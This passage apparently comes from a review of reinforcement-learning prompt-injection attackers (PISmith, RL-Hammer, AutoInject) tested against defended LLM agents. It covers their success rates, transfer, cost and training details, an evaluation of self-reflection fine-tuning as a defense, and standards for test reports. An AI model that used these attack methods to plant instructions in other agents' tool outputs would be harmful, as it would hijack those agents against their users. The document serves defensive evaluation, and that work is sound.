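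PISmith's extra weight on rare successes depends on r̄, the share of successes in a group. PISmith multiplies each success's advantage by

1 + (γ − 1)(τ − r̄)/τ

whenever r̄ is below a threshold τ. Suppose γ is 5, τ is 0.5 and one attack in a group of 16 succeeds. The multiplier is 4.5, so the success's advantage rises from 3.87 to about 17.4, while each failure stays at −0.26. But if no attack succeeds, there is nothing to multiply, so PISmith still needs an occasional success to learn from.

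### Success, transfer and cost

On InjecAgent, a benchmark of single-step agent tasks, RL-Hammer succeeded 98% of the time against both GPT-4o and Meta-SecAlign-8B, 77% against Claude 4 Sonnet and 72% against GPT-5. The results table doesn't support Wen and colleagues' claim that it reached at least 80% on every target. The benchmark combines 17 user tasks with 30 planted instructions, and the team split the combinations at random into training and test sets. Nearly every instruction in the test set had therefore appeared in training with a different user task, so these rates are little evidence of how well RL-Hammer would do with new instructions.

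Attacks transferred unevenly between models. The attacker trained on GPT-4o succeeded 70% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B but 1% of the time against GPT-5. None of the seven attackers trained without GPT-5 succeeded against it more than 1% of the time. A tester who had only those seven would have concluded that GPT-5 was safe from this method.

AutoInject's best-known result is 21.88% against Meta-SecAlign-70B on a set of especially hard AgentDojo tasks. Five of the six standard templates failed completely there, and the sixth reached 3.12%. These percentages match 7 successes and 1 success in 32 cases, so AutoInject's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 39%. Other attacks on the same model did much better on other tasks:

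| Attack on Meta-SecAlign-70B | Tasks | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AutoInject | Hardest AgentDojo tasks | 22% |
| Search from *The Attacker Moves Second* | 80 AgentDojo cases | 96% |
| RL-Hammer, trained on the 8B version | 100 InjecAgent cases | 99% |

These figures show that the result of a single adaptive attack, such as AutoInject's 22%, can greatly understate how vulnerable a model is. They can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and the attackers' access differ too much.

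The PISmith attacker was trained on one question-answering data set and tested on that and 12 others, which also covered document retrieval and long texts. *PISmith* reports that its attacker had the highest success rates of the eight attack methods compared, and that none of the eight defenses tested both resisted the attacker and kept the target useful.

The most efficient method depends on the number of cases. RL-Hammer's training takes about 99,000 attacks (310 cases × 8 attacks × 40 passes through the data), after which a new attack needs only one generation. AutoInject uses up to 260 queries per case, or nearly 247,000 for all 949 AgentDojo cases. PISmith's training on AgentDojo takes 44,800 attacks, according to the settings in *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for testing defenses.

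Comparisons by a method's own developers should be read with care. Chen and colleagues trained their method, AutoInject, and RL-Hammer against GPT-5-nano, then tested the attacks on other models. With one fixed goal, AutoInject succeeded 45.0% of the time against GPT-4o-mini, compared with 22.9% for RL-Hammer. However, RL-Hammer had a training budget of 3,900 queries, about 4% of what its developers had used. When *AutoDojo* gave RL-Hammer and PISmith their published training schedules instead of a smaller, matched budget, both improved against nearly every defense, PISmith substantially. AutoDojo's own attack was still the strongest against eight defenses, so it is worth testing with more than one kind of attacker.

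### A defense that held

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, trained agents to learn from their own mistakes:

1. They planted instructions in the tool outputs of 402 ordinary tasks.
2. At each step, they sampled three actions from the agent, some of which followed the planted instructions.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a short reflection that restated the user's goal, identified the injection and explained why the correct action was better than the agent's bad ones.
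4. They fine-tuned the agent to write such reflections and then take the correct action.

The table compares three versions of Llama-3.1-8B. For RL-Hammer, the team trained separate attackers against each version.

| Version | Fixed attack, AgentDojo | RL-Hammer, InjecAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 7.6% | 98.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 0.95% | 69.5% |
| Self-reflection | 1.3% | 17.5% |

Meta-SecAlign performs as well as the new defense against the fixed attack but fails about four times as often against the trained attacker. Self-reflection also worked on Qwen3-8B, where RL-Hammer's success rate was 17.0%, compared with 59.5% on the undefended model. Versions trained without the agent's own mistakes did no better than the undefended model, at 60–65%, so the protection seems to come from learning from those mistakes.

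The test was fairly weak, however. Wang and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 passes through the data, half as many as RL-Hammer's developers had used. On Meta-SecAlign-8B, the success rate was highest on the last pass, and the original, longer training had reached 98%. The attackers against self-reflection on Llama peaked earlier, at 26.5% on pass 13, so longer training might not have helped. But they may have stopped improving because they had too few successes to learn from, as often happens against a strong target.

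Each result is also an average over two attacker runs, while a real attacker would use the better one. An average of 17.5% could come from one run that reached 35% and another that reached 0%. The team used RL-Hammer's standard method and didn't design an attack around the reflection step. All 100 test cases were single-step tasks, though the overlap between training and test instructions gave the attacker some help. The results are good evidence that self-reflection resists RL-Hammer better than Meta-SecAlign does, but weak evidence that it would limit a determined attacker to 17.5%.

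### What a test report should state

What the attacker knows about a defense can change the result considerably. Against MELON on Llama-3.3-70B, the search in *The Attacker Moves Second* succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% with the paper and code. Evaluators should report what the attacker knew and what it saw after each query. Developers should assume that outsiders will eventually learn how a defense works, since trained attackers have also got past detectors.

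A report should give the number of attacks the model made in training and say whether its success rate was still rising at the end. If the model also trained on an easier target, the report should give the success rate on the defended target separately. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reports a weak test honestly. An untrained, random-search version of AutoInject failed in all 50 attempts against GPT-5.4, five for each of ten cases. The paper gives the $25 budget and says that the result doesn't show that trained attackers would fail.

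When there isn't enough money to train an attacker against the target model, its success rate is a starting point and gives little indication of how far training could raise it. Yin and colleagues could afford only to run their existing attacker against GPT-5.6-Sol, where it succeeded in 7.3% of cases within ten attempts. On GPT-5.6-Terra, the attacker had started at 6.1%, and training against that model raised its success rate to 45.0%.

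Results depend on whether the test covered the whole system or only the model, because a filter, a confirmation step or a fixed plan may stop an attack that the model alone would follow. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently asked for clarification before acting, which AgentDojo can't handle because it is designed for agents that act at once. In a real product, the outcome would depend on the user's answer. The model's settings also affect results. The self-reflection version of Qwen3-8B followed AgentDojo's fixed attack 14.3% of the time with reasoning turned off, compared with 1.05% with it on.

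An attack success rate on a defended agent means little without the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes. PIGuard reduced that share from 74% to 39% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Self-reflection raised it from 27.8% to 37.1% on Llama-3.1-8B but lowered it from 60.8% to 51.5% on Qwen3-8B, so developers need to measure the effect on the model they plan to release.
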